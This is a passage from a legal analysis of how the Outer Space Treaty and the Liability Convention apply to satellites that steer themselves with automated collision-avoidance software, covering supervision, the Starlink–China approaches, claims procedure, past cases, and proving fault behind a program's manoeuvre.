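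Article VI requires supervision of "activities", which allows officials to examine what people decided in advance, such as the threshold, the assumed size of the satellites and the latest time for a manoeuvre, and then check whether the software behaves accordingly. They also have to keep checking, because a company can change the behaviour of thousands of satellites by changing one number. SpaceX's threshold is now about 33 times lower than in 2021. If the regulator did not know when it changed, that would be hard to reconcile with "continuing supervision". Licence conditions that require regular reports are one way to learn of such changes.

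Suppose that a satellite from such a fleet swerves into the path of a crewed space station. The two readings lead to different results in only one of these cases:

| What happened | Strict reading | Diligence reading |
|---|---|---|
| The company chose a reckless threshold and the regulator never asked about it | The State answers | The State answers |
| The company hid a known software fault from a careful regulator | The State answers | The State does not answer |
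| A part failed without warning although company and regulator had both taken care | Probably no breach | No breach |

Automation probably makes the middle case more common, because regulators rely heavily on what companies tell them about the software. It also exposes a weakness in the diligence reading, because a State could protect itself by knowing as little as possible about the software unless diligence includes a duty to find out how it works.

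### Legal control and real-time command

Under Article VIII, the State of registry "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over its object in space. One might argue that a State gives up control when nobody on the ground chooses the manoeuvres, because "control" must mean something more than "jurisdiction" and a State can hardly retain what its company has handed to a program.

A State's legal authority over a satellite does not depend on real-time command of it. SpaceX's engineers, not the US government, operated Starlink's thrusters, and when they gave the job to software, the government could still order the company to switch that software off. If a loss of command ended legal control, no State would have authority over any dead satellite. Yet the defunct Kosmos 2251 remained under Russian jurisdiction and control when it hit Iridium 33, although nobody could command it.

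The law of the sea also uses the phrase "jurisdiction and control", which a State must exercise over ships that fly its flag. The State does this through rules and inspections, and a ship keeps its nationality when the captain turns on the autopilot. Martin and Freeland also conclude that the State of registry keeps control over space objects with AI components.

Real-time command still matters for supervision. If a company launched a satellite that nobody could override, the State of registry would have the authority to give orders that nobody could carry out. That would be a good reason to ask whether that State should have authorised the launch. Starlink satellites can apparently be overridden, since SpaceX turned off automatic avoidance on one of them in 2021 at OneWeb's request.

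### Due regard and consultation

Article IX requires States to act in space with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties. The treaty does not define "due regard", but the term also appears in the law of the sea. In a 2015 arbitration between Mauritius and the United Kingdom over the Chagos Archipelago, the tribunal weighed the importance of the rights on each side, how badly the activity would impair them and whether there were alternatives. On that approach, an operator owes a crewed station more consideration than a small uncrewed satellite, especially if changing speed by a few centimetres per second would keep its spacecraft well clear.

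Article IX also requires a State to consult before it or its nationals go ahead with a planned activity if it has "reason to believe" that the activity would cause potentially harmful interference with the peaceful activities of others. A State that fears such interference from someone else's plans may request consultation. "Interference" includes physical interference, so it is broader than the ITU's term "harmful interference", which covers only radio. The treaty sets no distance or probability threshold for consultation and no deadline for it, and a State that has consulted without reaching agreement may still proceed.

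For automated fleets, whether governments can consult in time depends on what counts as the planned activity. If it is a single manoeuvre, consultation is nearly impossible. In 2021 Starlink satellites moved about 12 hours before closest approach, and a government would have to learn of the plan, recognise the danger and reach its counterpart within that time. If the activity is the constellation together with its rules for manoeuvring, governments can consult before launch about the threshold for manoeuvring, who gives way, and how other operators get the ephemerides. This reading fits the word "planned" better, since a single manoeuvre may not be planned until hours before it happens.

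### China's complaint about two Starlink satellites

China brought a dispute of this kind to the UN in December 2021. *Renseignements fournis conformément au Traité sur les principes régissant les activités* (Permanent Mission of China to the UN, 2021), a short note of complaint to the Secretary-General, describes two approaches by Starlink satellites to the Chinese space station, which was orbiting at around 390 kilometres. Starlink-1095 had flown at about 555 kilometres for more than a year before descending to about 382 kilometres between 16 May and 24 June. It came close to the station on 1 July, and the station moved out of the way that evening. Starlink-2305 approached in October, and the Chinese controllers could not predict its manoeuvres.

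McDowell's reconstruction, which The Space Review reproduced, suggests that both spacecraft took evasive action in July. The station changed its orbit about three and a half hours before the predicted pass, and the Starlink satellite appears to have made a small avoidance burn around the same time, apparently without contact between the two sides. In October the station moved almost 19 hours before the predicted pass, and the Starlink satellite does not seem to have reacted. If Starlink satellites normally moved 12 hours before closest approach, the station had already moved away before this one would have acted, so its inaction may not have been negligent, even though it looks that way.

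China relied on Article V, under which States must immediately report "phenomena" in space that could endanger astronauts, and it reminded the other parties of Article VI. It did not mention Article IX or ask for consultations. Listner, in *China, Article V, Starlink, and hybrid warfare*, calls the use of Article V "curious" and notes that the United States did not challenge it. The use of Article V does seem a stretch, because "phenomena" suggests natural hazards more than satellites, and China took five months to make a report that was due immediately. At the end of December, the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said more bluntly that the United States "ignores its obligations under international treaties" (Hong Kong Free Press, *China slams US after space station's close encounters with Elon Musk's satellites*, 2021).

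The United States replied through its Permanent Mission to the UN in *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* (2022). It called both satellites American spacecraft and did not disown them on the ground that a private company ran them. That is modest evidence that the United States accepts attribution under Article VI, even for satellites with automated avoidance. But it did not admit a breach. It affirmed that it complied with the treaty, without citing a particular article, and pointed to the UN's voluntary guidelines on the sustainability of space activities. It said that the approaches had not met the US military's criteria for an emergency warning, that it knew of no Chinese attempt to make contact, and that it preferred to handle such matters bilaterally.

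On 10 February, Zhao said China had emailed several times without getting an answer. Breaking Defense reported that he also said the United States was "in no position to unilaterally set a threshold" for emergencies, and that he offered a permanent communication channel. Two days later, China began publishing the station's orbit daily.

Zhao's objection about the threshold exposes a weakness in Article IX. A State must consult only if it has reason to believe that there will be interference, and the United States had concluded by its own criteria that there was no emergency. The Space Review compared this with NASA's practice for the International Space Station, where controllers pay attention to any object predicted to enter a box of 4 by 50 by 50 kilometres around the station. A pass within one kilometre would be well inside that box. The comparison is only suggestive, because entering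 the box leads to an assessment but not always to a manoeuvre.

SpaceX had the best information about its satellites' plans, but it is unclear how widely it was shared. Bill Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice president, said in November 2021 that the company gave information on close approaches to the State Department, "but I don't know what happens after". China could have requested consultation under Article IX after the July approach, more than three months before the one in October.

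### Exchanges in 2025 and 2026

Contact between the two countries has since improved a little. Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, told a conference in Sydney on 2 October 2025 that China's space agency had contacted NASA about a conjunction for the first time the day before. It proposed that the Chinese satellite move and NASA's stay on its course, according to *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*. NASA had for years sent such messages to China, through a channel that Drew called "extremely crude: emails and dropboxes", The Space Review reported. Consultation under Article IX ought to produce results such as an agreement on which satellite moves.

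Companies have also begun to argue in public. According to Ma's *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*, Starlink's Michael Nicolls complained on 13 December 2025 that nobody had coordinated the release of nine satellites from a Chinese rocket, and that one had passed about 200 metres from Starlink-6079. CAS Space, the launch company, replied that this would have happened nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated, long after its mission ended, but it offered to coordinate. IBTimes UK's *Starlink Executive Says China's Satellite Launch Lacked 'Coordination,' Risking Everyone in Space* reported that Nicolls welcomed the offer. State responsibility under Article VI continues after a launch company's mission ends, because somebody is still operating the satellites and some State has to supervise them.

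China complained about Starlink again on 29 December 2025, at an informal meeting of Security Council members. According to a translation in China in Space's *China Lodges Informal Complaint Against Starlink, U.S. Commercial Satellite Constellations*, its representative cited the two approaches of 2021 and a recent break-up that had left more than a hundred pieces of debris. He said that States bear responsibility for their companies' space activities, and that a country that fails to supervise them "must and should also bear responsibility". The word "also" fits the strict reading, in which poor supervision is an additional breach, but a political speech is weak evidence for such a fine point. Much of the complaint concerned military uses and unlicensed internet service, and it did not mention avoidance software.

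A UN expert group on tracking and sharing data about space objects met in Vienna in February 2026. American officials hoped it would make China more open about its satellites, according to Breaking Defense's *New UN forum seeks busting space traffic cooperation barriers* (2026).

A more hostile approach followed on 17 October, when the Russian military satellite Kosmos 2612 came within about a kilometre, and possibly a few hundred metres, of ICEYE-X36, an American-registered radar satellite with ties to the Ukrainian war effort. Space Scout, in *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026), reports that the operator had not consented and considers the approach a likely violation of international law. Wall (2026), in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft*, quotes a commentator who saw it as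 a show of military prowess.

Attribution is simple because the satellite belongs to the Russian military. Article IX sets no minimum distance, but an unannounced approach this close is hard to reconcile with its requirement of due regard. Such an approach would be even more dangerous if the target steered itself, because its software might respond as it would to an ordinary conjunction while the pursuer kept changing course.

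## How a damage claim works under the Liability Convention

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty covers compensation in a single sentence. A launching State is "internationally liable" if its space object or any part of it causes damage to another party to the treaty, or to that party's people or companies, on Earth, in the air or in space. Pedrazzi points out that the article does not mention fault or a wrongful act, does not make clear whether a State has any defence, and does not state any link to Article VI, under which States are responsible for private companies' activities in space. It also contains no procedure for making a claim.

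Diplomats were already negotiating a separate compensation treaty when they agreed on that sentence. The talks began in 1963, according to UNOOSA, the UN's space office, and the General Assembly approved the Liability Convention in 1971. Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden abstained. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada, which became the only State known to have made a claim under the Convention.

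The Irish Department of Foreign Affairs reproduces the full text of the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972). A hypothetical claim shows how its articles work together. Suppose a self-steering satellite from State A swerves to avoid debris and hits an $80 million weather satellite owned by a company in State B. A year later, a fragment from the collision destroys a $60 million satellite from State C.

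### What counts as damage

Under Article I, damage means death, injury or other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property belonging to a State, a person, a company or an intergovernmental organisation. B's weather satellite qualifies as property. A "space object" includes its component parts, its launch vehicle and that vehicle's parts. Pedrazzi adds that lawyers take this definition to cover dead satellites and fragments, so State C can also claim for damage caused by the fragment.

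State A cannot avoid the claim by arguing that the mistake happened in a data centre. The Convention applies to damage that a space object causes, and A's satellite hit the weather satellite. It makes no difference whether the program steering A's satellite ran on board or on the ground.

The Convention probably offers no compensation for losses from a near miss. If the weather satellite had dodged in time, its owner would have lost some propellant and perhaps a few weeks of the satellite's working life. B could try to claim the propellant as lost property, but its own company burned it, and Pedrazzi thinks the causal link between object and damage must be sufficiently direct. Automated fleets cause one another far more losses of this kind than actual wreckage. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether a lost radio signal counts as damage.

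### On the ground and in orbit

If A's satellite had hit a house in State B, A would be absolutely liable under Article II, and B would have to show only that the satellite was A's and that it caused the damage.

State A has one defence to absolute liability, in Article VI of the Convention. It can reduce or escape payment by proving that the claimant State, or people it represents, contributed to the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. Taking home a radioactive fragment after officials have told everyone to keep away might count as gross negligence. State A loses this defence if the damage resulted from its own activities that broke international law, including the Outer Space Treaty. A State that never supervised the company involved may therefore be unable to use the defence.

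In orbit, Article III applies, and A pays only if A itself, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. The next section covers what fault means when software chose the manoeuvre. Article III applies to people as well as hardware. If A's satellite hit a crewed station and killed an astronaut, the astronaut's government would have to prove fault, but it would not have to if the same satellite killed a citizen on the ground. The drafters reserved absolute liability for what Pedrazzi calls "innocent victims", people who had taken no part in a dangerous activity.

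### When fragments hit a third State

State C's satellite had nothing to do with the first collision. Article IV makes A and B jointly and severally liable to C, so C can demand the whole $60 million from either of them. A and B then divide the cost between themselves according to how far each was at fault. If A was 75% at fault because of a reckless avoidance rule, and B 25% because its company had not shared its ephemeris, A ends up paying $45 million and B $15 million. If nobody can establish the extent of each State's fault, they pay $30 million each.

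That equal split could become important for autonomous decisions, because two programs may have reacted to each other and the records of both may have been destroyed with the satellites. But it applies only once A and B are liable to C. Because C's loss was in orbit, C must first show that at least one of them was at fault. If the fragment had instead survived re-entry and landed in C, their liability would have been absolute, and they would have shared the compensation equally even if nobody ever found out why the satellites collided. The equal split also doesn't help B recover its own $80 million from A. That claim falls under Article III, and if B cannot prove fault, its company bears the loss.

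The Convention lets C claim from both States if "either" was at fault, so on a literal reading B might have to pay C in full even if A alone was to blame. B could then claim the money back from A, but would bear the loss if A refused to pay.

### Several launching States

Article V makes States that launch an object together jointly and severally liable, and it treats the State that provides the territory or facility as a participant. In April 2021, OneWeb-0178, a British company's satellite launched from Russia, passed Starlink-1546. Britain counts as a launching State alongside Russia under the strict reading of the Outer Space Treaty's Article VI, which Pedrazzi calls the prevailing one. If the satellites had collided through OneWeb's fault, the United States could have claimed the full amount from Russia, which would then have had to seek reimbursement from Britain.

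Launching States can agree in advance how to share such costs, but the victim may still claim full compensation from any of them. Governments are beginning to make arrangements for missions in which one country's spacecraft handles another's. EconoTimes' *UK Publishes Summary of UK-New Zealand Satellite-Servicing Liability Framework* (2026) reported on 4 December that the UK and New Zealand had a non-binding arrangement for assigning responsibility in joint missions to service satellites or remove debris. It covers five stages of a mission and leaves insurance and risk controls to separate agreements for each one.

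### From diplomatic note to award

The company that owned the weather satellite cannot file a claim under the Convention. Under Article VIII, only its government can, and the government may choose not to, for example to avoid a dispute with A. For other victims, the State where the damage happened may claim if the State of nationality has not. If neither has claimed, the State where the victim permanently lives may do so.

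Under Article VII, the Convention does not cover damage to the launching State's own nationals. If the weather satellite had belonged to another company in State A, its owner could have claimed only under A's national law. This exclusion affects a lot of traffic, because SpaceX runs about two-thirds of all active satellites, and other American operators cannot claim against the United States under the Convention if one of those satellites damages theirs. The article also excludes damage to foreigners while they help to operate the space object, or while they are near a launch or recovery site at the launching State's invitation.

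B presents its claim through diplomatic channels. If it has no diplomatic relations with A, it can ask another State to present the claim or, if A and B are both UN members, go through the UN Secretary-General. B's company does not have to sue in A's courts first. It may sue there instead, but B cannot claim under the Convention while a lawsuit over the same damage is under way.

Under Article XXII, a claim against an organisation that has accepted the Convention, such as ESA, must first be presented to the organisation itself. The claimant can pursue the organisation's member States only if the organisation has not paid an agreed or determined sum within six months. If the organisation is the victim, one of its member States must present the claim.

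Under Article X, B has one year to claim from the date the damage occurred or the liable launching State was identified. If B did not know of the damage or could not identify that State, the year starts when B learned the facts, or when it should have learned them through due diligence. State C may need this extra time if it knows at first only that its satellite has gone silent. Better tracking will help claimants like C, but it may also make the year start earlier, because they could reasonably be expected to find out sooner. A State that does not yet know the full extent of its loss must still claim in time, but it can revise the amount until a year after the full extent is known.

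The Convention sets no upper limit on compensation. Article XII requires enough to restore the victim to the condition it would have been in without the damage, in accordance with international law and "the principles of justice and equity". For the weather satellite, that would normally be its value just before the collision, which may be far below the price of a new one. A pays in B's currency unless B asks for A's.

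If negotiations fail, either side can insist on a claims commission under Articles XIV to XX. The commission usually has three members, one chosen by each side and a chairman whom they choose together. A cannot block it by refusing to appoint anyone, because the chairman can then decide alone at B's request. The following dates assume a collision on 1 March 2027, immediate identification of A, and two governments that use all the time available to them:

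| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| B presents its claim with full documentation | One year from the damage | 1 March 2028 |
| The two States negotiate | One year, then either may request a commission | 1 March 2029 |
| They try to agree on a chairman | Four months from the request | 1 July 2029 |
| The UN Secretary-General appoints one instead | Two more months | 1 September 2029 |
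| The commission decides | One year, unless it needs an extension | 1 September 2030 |

After three and a half years, B may still have no enforceable decision. The commission must publish its decision with reasons, but under Article XIX the decision is binding only if both parties have agreed that it will be. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must "consider in good faith". Pedrazzi regards this as the Convention's main flaw and describes the procedure as reinforced conciliation that comes close to arbitration.

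A State can declare in advance that it will accept decisions as binding, but only in disputes with States that have declared the same. In July 2023, the UK Government, one of three governments that keep the treaty's official records, listed such declarations by Austria, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden. The list included none from the United States, Russia, China or Britain, although it covers only documents deposited in London. An award over a collision between an American and a Chinese satellite would therefore most likely be a recommendation, unless the two governments agreed after the collision to make it binding.

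The Convention also does not require states to hand over evidence. The commission sets its own procedure and could ask A for telemetry and software logs, but the Convention gives it no way to compel A to produce them.

### A status that survives a sale

State A became a launching State when the satellite was launched, and no article of the Convention ends that status. Via Satellite's *Satellite Sales and International Liability* (2012) sums up the rule as "once a launching state, always a launching state". Suppose that three years before the collision, A's company had sold the satellite to a company in State D, which took no part in the launch, and that the buyer had installed its own avoidance software.

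If the satellite later falls on a house, A has to pay, even if no official in A has seen the new software. D, whose company controls the satellite, owes nothing under the Convention. Watanabe (2016) gives a similar example and calls the burden on the selling State unjust.

Dasgupta (2016), in *On-Orbit Transfer of Satellites between States*, explains that the drafters made this choice because there were then only two major space powers, nearly every other State was a potential victim, and launch was the riskiest phase of a mission. A State can also control what leaves its territory more easily than what its citizens do elsewhere. A fixed status also protects victims, since A cannot escape liability by letting a company sell an ageing satellite to a buyer in a country outside the Convention.

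For collisions in orbit, the sale of a satellite can leave a gap in liability. A is liable only if the fault was its own or that of people for whom it is responsible. Dasgupta argues that responsibility for the satellite's activities passes to the buyer's State, D. If so, A is no longer responsible for the careless new owner, and D is not liable under the Convention because it is not a launching State. B would then have to prove that A itself was at fault, perhaps for allowing a sale to an obviously incompetent buyer, or go without compensation under the Convention.

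Pedrazzi's account of registration offers a way to close the gap, because it treats the State of registry as at least one of the States responsible for the object. If A still has the satellite on its register, the new owner may count as a person for whom A is responsible. That protects B, but it makes A answer for software that it has the legal power to regulate but cannot regulate in practice. B could also accuse D of breaching the Outer Space Treaty, though it would then have to rely on the general law of State responsibility.

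Governments that acquire satellites this way have tried to avoid being treated as launching States. In the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2002), Britain denied being the launching State of eight Inmarsat satellites, which came under a British licence when Inmarsat changed from an intergovernmental organisation into a British company. The Netherlands took the same position on NSS-6 and NSS-7, two communications satellites that a Dutch company, New Skies, received only after they had reached orbit. According to the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 29 July 2003 from the Permanent Mission* (2003), the Dutch government nevertheless accepted responsibility for their operation under Article VI and claimed jurisdiction and control under Article VIII. It also denied being their State of registry, although jurisdiction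 under Article VIII depends on that status.

Dasgupta accepts that the buyer of a second-hand satellite does not become a launching State, but rejects the Dutch argument for NSS-6 and NSS-7. New Skies had designed the satellites to suit its customers' business plans, and a State that procures a launch is a launching State even if others carry it out. This seems right, because if the delivery date in a sales contract decided the matter, any company could spare its government liability by agreeing to take delivery in orbit. Sweden took the opposite approach when a Swedish company bought the British satellite BSB-1A, and entered the satellite in its national register. Since only launching States may do that, Dasgupta concludes that Sweden also took on a launching State's liability. Britain and the United States would remain liable too.

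In late 2025 the Australian company HEO bought a working satellite from Satellogic and renamed it Continuum-1. The Space Review's *Ownership without oversight* reports that HEO used it for close approaches to other satellites in February 2026, while Australia's space agency had no legal power even to ask about its manoeuvres. The United States remains a launching State because the satellite was launched years earlier on a Falcon 9 from Cape Canaveral, but Australia never was one. The article suggests that a launching State could transfer its liability to another government by formal agreement, but this would bind only the two governments. The victim could still claim from the original launching State, which would then have to recover the money from the other government.

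A launching State could protect itself by refusing to approve sales. A symposium speaker said that the State had an incentive to "control or even block" sales, according to Via Satellite, which doubted that governments did so in practice.

### Cosmos 954

The only known claim arose from the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 with a nuclear reactor on board. *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), a page of documents reproduced by Japan's space agency (JAXA), describes debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally. The Soviet Union had given no warning, and its ambassador said later that day that any surviving parts might have come down near the Aleutian Islands.

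The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost C$13.97 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs it would have had anyway. According to Pedrazzi, Canada presented the claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the first anniversary of the crash.

Nobody had died and no building had been hit, so Canada had to explain what the damage was. It argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that Canada had a duty to limit the harm by cleaning up. It relied on absolute liability under Article II of the Liability Convention and on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, and said the satellite's intrusion had also violated its sovereignty.

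On 2 April 1981, after negotiations without a commission, the Soviet Union agreed to pay Canada C$3 million, about half the claim and about a fifth of the full cost. The settlement covered "all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite but did not mention the Convention, and the Soviet Union never expressly admitted liability under it. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted non-binding principles on nuclear power in space that supported Canada's view of clean-up costs.

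Canada had an unusually easy case. Soviet officials had admitted that the debris was theirs, one fragment had Cyrillic lettering on it, and Canada did not need to prove fault. Even so, payment took more than three years to arrange.

### Iridium 33 and Kosmos 2251

The collision of the American Iridium 33 with the defunct Russian Kosmos 2251 in February 2009 is a closer guide to what would happen after a bad autonomous manoeuvre. It happened in orbit, where the claimant has to prove fault, and one satellite could have avoided the other. The United States and Russia were both parties to the Convention and knew whose satellites had collided. Neither is known to have made a claim, and the one-year limit for claims over the loss of the satellites ran out in February 2010.

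Neither government had a strong case. Russia had lost a satellite that no longer worked, so it had little damage to claim for. The United States would have had to show that leaving a dead satellite in orbit was a fault, although no binding international rule required its removal. Russia could have replied that only Iridium 33 was able to dodge. Russia was also a launching State of Iridium 33, which a Russian Proton rocket had launched from Baikonur in Kazakhstan in 1997. Article III covers damage by the space object of "another launching State", and it is unclear how that applies when one State helped to launch both satellites.

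Because no one filed a claim, neither government had to take a legal position on whether an operator must check for conjunctions, or at what probability of collision it must move. After a future collision, a claimant would have no earlier award or settlement to cite on these questions.

No claim over a collision in orbit had become public by early December 2026. Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention (1972)*, a glossary entry reviewed that September, still lists Cosmos 954 as the only formal use of the Convention. Governments could have kept a claim private, since the Convention requires publication only of a claims commission's decision, and no commission is known to have sat. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *New Avenues of Space Sustainability*, call fault-based liability "nearly inoperative in practice" because poor tracking makes it hard to prove which object did the damage. That is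 a good explanation for the lack of claims over collisions with small fragments, but not over the 2009 collision, where both satellites were identified.

The 2009 collision could still lead to a claim, because fragments of both satellites remain in orbit. If a fragment destroyed a third country's satellite, the one-year period would start again from the date of that damage or the date the liable States were identified. The country could claim against the United States and Russia under Article IV, but it would have to prove that at least one of them was at fault in 2009.

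## Can fault be proved when software chose the manoeuvre?

Under Article III of the Liability Convention, compensation for a collision in orbit depends on the fault of the launching State or "the fault of persons for whom it is responsible". When a program chose the manoeuvre, the claimant therefore has to find a mistake by a person or organisation behind the program, and the Convention does not define what kind of mistake is enough.

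### The meanings of fault

In *Autonomizing Outer Space*, Li (2025) explains that the Convention's drafters deliberately left out a standard of care, the level of carefulness the law expects. Space activities were new and accidents seemed unlikely, so the drafters thought that arguing over a standard would delay the treaty for little benefit. No later treaty has set one. When a US Senate committee examined the Convention, the American government reportedly equated fault with negligence, but that was only one party's view.

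Lawyers have suggested several meanings of "fault", but they have no similar treaties to guide them. *State liability for space object collisions* (Dennerley, 2018) calls the Liability Convention the only fault-based liability regime in international law, and proposes borrowing a definition of fault from general international law.

The wording of the Convention counts against reading "fault" as a blameworthy state of mind, such as that of an engineer who orders a manoeuvre knowing it is dangerous. Article VI, on the defence to absolute liability, expressly mentions "gross negligence" and acts done "with intent to cause damage", but the drafters used no similar words in Article III. If fault did require a blameworthy state of mind, the claimant would have to prove what people at the company knew, because a program has no state of mind in the legal sense.

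Fault can also mean a departure from a standard of care, whatever the person was thinking. Chatzipanagiotis (2020) reaches this reading in *Whose Fault Is It?* by applying the usual rules of treaty interpretation. He considers a launching State at fault if it did not behave reasonably and appropriately, in the circumstances, to prevent the damage. He argues that both States in a collision chose to take part in a dangerous activity, so the one that behaved badly should pay. Gabriele Redigonda, in the essays by Bratu and colleagues, also bases fault on due diligence. The weakness of this reading is that States have never agreed what a careful satellite operator does, though the guidelines and practices covered in a later section might fill that gap.

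Some lawyers equate fault with a breach of international law, which means the claimant does not always have to prove carelessness as well. For collisions in orbit, this definition is too broad because it includes breaches that did not cause the collision, such as forgetting to register a satellite. It is also too narrow because hardly any binding international rules govern when or how an operator must manoeuvre. The claimant would probably have to rely on the duty of due regard in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, and a tribunal would have to apply that duty by assessing how careful the State had been. For two working satellites, a test of breach and a test of carelessness would therefore usually lead to the same result.

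Chatzipanagiotis also mentions a much wider meaning, taken from the space lawyer Frans von der Dunk, in which fault may be a choice between two courses of action when the chosen one led to damage and the other would not have. Taken literally, that would make an operator at fault for any avoidance manoeuvre that ended in a collision if staying on course would have been safe, which comes close to absolute liability. The standard-of-care reading fits Article III best. It is also the most practical for automated satellites, because a claimant can look for evidence of what people did without proving what they were thinking.

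### The argument that autonomy leaves a gap

In their 2021 article on autonomous space objects, Bratu and colleagues call it a "liability gap" when liability cannot be attributed to anyone. They expect no particular difficulty with absolute liability, but the lack of human control is a greater problem for claims that depend on fault.

Gal, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Space*, base their version of the argument on the word "persons". They reason that the law treats companies as persons, but human beings ultimately make a company's decisions. No law gives a satellite legal personality, and a machine's decision may involve no human judgement. They conclude that such a decision will probably not count as the "fault of persons". They add that liability for human acts or omissions fails if nobody could have prevented the damage except by deciding not to use AI. They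 do not want the decision to launch such a satellite to count as fault by itself because that would hold back the technology, which is an argument about policy more than about the meaning of Article III.

Other authors put more weight on unpredictability. Bratu and Freeland (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Space Liability and Regulation for the Future*, note that traditional theories of liability centre on foreseeability. A system that learns from its surroundings may behave in ways its designers did not expect, especially if it keeps changing after deployment. Graham, Thangavel and Martin (2023), in *New Challenges for International Space Law*, warn that outputs can be highly unpredictable even when the designers have specified every initial parameter. They say the Convention does not directly address AI, which causes confusion over causation and fault. They also expect a launching State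 to resist paying for a poorly designed system that another launching State procured.

Chatzipanagiotis sees a particular problem with causation. Under Article III, the claimant has to connect the fault to the satellite's harmful behaviour, and that behaviour to the damage. The claimant must show that the damage would not have happened without the fault, and that it was a foreseeable and not too remote consequence. Chatzipanagiotis thinks the claimant is likely to fail on foreseeability if a program teaches itself what to do, because its operator may be unable to foresee the result.

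Li objects that to prove fault, a claimant would probably have to understand how the AI reached its decision, which may be very hard. If one AI system analysed the data and another carried out the response, the claimant would also have to identify which one failed. Even then, there would be no agreed standard for calling the decision faulty. Li expects launching States to argue that they breached no duty and that the autonomous system alone caused the harm.

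Martin and Freeland doubt more generally that fault-based liability suits cases involving robots and AI. But a claimant has less need to prove what went wrong inside a program if they can prove that the people responsible for it were careless.

### The people behind the program

Chatzipanagiotis answers the argument about persons by reading the "person" in Article III as the entity responsible for operating the satellite, whose fault consists of what people did or failed to do. Using AI does not change this. The equally authentic French text supports his reading. It refers to *personnes dont il doit répondre*, people for whom the State must answer, a phrase also found in the French Civil Code. The code goes on to cover damage caused by things in someone's keeping, but Article III has no such addition. A claimant therefore cannot attribute fault to the satellite itself, but does not have to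 prove that the software is a person.

Harm from an unpredictable manoeuvre may still be foreseeable in law. The test in negligence law is often whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if not the exact sequence of events. A person who lets an untrained dog loose beside a busy road cannot know which car will swerve, but can foresee an accident. Similarly, an operator may be unable to predict a particular manoeuvre but knows that a bad one can cause a collision.

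Even if a model is opaque, a claimant may be able to get some of the evidence they need from it. If the company has kept the exact version of the program and its inputs, an expert can rerun the conjunction, vary it thousands of times and measure how often the program fails. This may not reveal why it fails, but it can show that careful testing would have exposed the problem. The method is less useful if the program kept learning in orbit and nobody saved the version that made the decision.

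The designers may have been careless if the program treats every approaching object as debris, even a satellite that can manoeuvre, or if they left out a safe response to missing data or a way for a person to intervene. The claimant would want the specification, the hazard analysis and any record of safer designs that the company rejected. A competitor's system that already had the missing feature would help show that the feature was practical.

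A report of 100 successful tests is weak evidence that a company took enough care. If a program fails in one encounter out of 1,000, a company that simulates 100 independent encounters has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, because 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. With 3,000 simulations, the chance falls to about 5%. For Starlink, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would have meant about 356 failed avoidance manoeuvres in the year to the end of May 2026, although most would probably not have caused a collision.

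The claimant would also need to know what the tests covered. Chatzipanagiotis lists the quality and quantity of training data among the possible sources of fault. The two experimental systems described earlier learned to avoid debris, which does not change course in response to a satellite's manoeuvres. If an operator used either system around other self-steering satellites without further testing, and it failed to predict another satellite's manoeuvre, the operator could hardly claim that the failure was unforeseeable. Luna and colleagues' system also failed in 25 of 1,000 simulated episodes, so anyone deploying it unchanged would know that failures were likely.

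A sound program can make a bad decision if someone gives it the wrong settings. If an engineer enters half the true combined radius of two satellites, the calculated probability of collision falls to about a quarter. A real risk of 2 in 10,000 would appear as 1 in 20,000, and a satellite set to manoeuvre at 1 in 10,000 would stay on course. To prove such an error, the claimant needs the settings at the time of the decision and a record of who changed them. A copy made after the accident may already contain a correction.

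An operator may be at fault for deploying software outside the conditions for which its supplier designed it, or for failing to install an important update. The supplier's instructions and list of known faults would help to prove this, along with the operator's release records. If the manual warned against using the software near crewed stations and the operator did so anyway, the claimant might not need to know how the program made its decision. But if the supplier knew of the problem and did not disclose it, the fault may lie with the supplier.

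SpaceX attributed all 22 of its reported avoidance failures in the six months to the end of May 2026 to bad or late information. Such faults may be easier to prove than faults in the program, because other operators and the screening service may have copies of the data. Someone other than the satellite's operator may also be responsible. SpaceX blamed three of the failures on an outage at Space-Track, which the US military runs. If the military carelessly caused a similar outage that led to a collision with a foreign satellite, the claimant could try to rely on the United States' own fault, even if SpaceX had done nothing wrong.

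Staff supervising the software may ignore alarms or have too little time to stop a manoeuvre. Chatzipanagiotis compares this with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight-control system left pilots too little time to react. A person who has only a few seconds to veto a manoeuvre offers little protection, so a company should not escape fault merely by employing one. Staffing records and alarm logs would show whether anyone could realistically have intervened.

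The State may also be at fault for poor supervision. Despite their doubts about the word "persons", Gal and colleagues think the duty to authorise and supervise space activities could supply a standard of care. They look to the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI for possible forms of oversight, such as human review, real-time monitoring with the power to switch a system off, and limits on what the system may do. The oversight needed would depend on what the satellite does. They also think a launching State could sometimes reduce or avoid its own fault by relying on supervision by the operator's home State. Licence files may reveal what a regulator asked, but the claimant still has to show that better supervision would probably have prevented the collision.

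### Failures without a careless person

Suppose an operator tests a program thoroughly on realistic encounters, limits what it can do and monitors it properly. An unusual combination of inputs then produces a dangerous manoeuvre that no reasonable test would have revealed. If nobody was careless, the victim cannot prove fault, and the damaged satellite's owner or insurer bears the loss.

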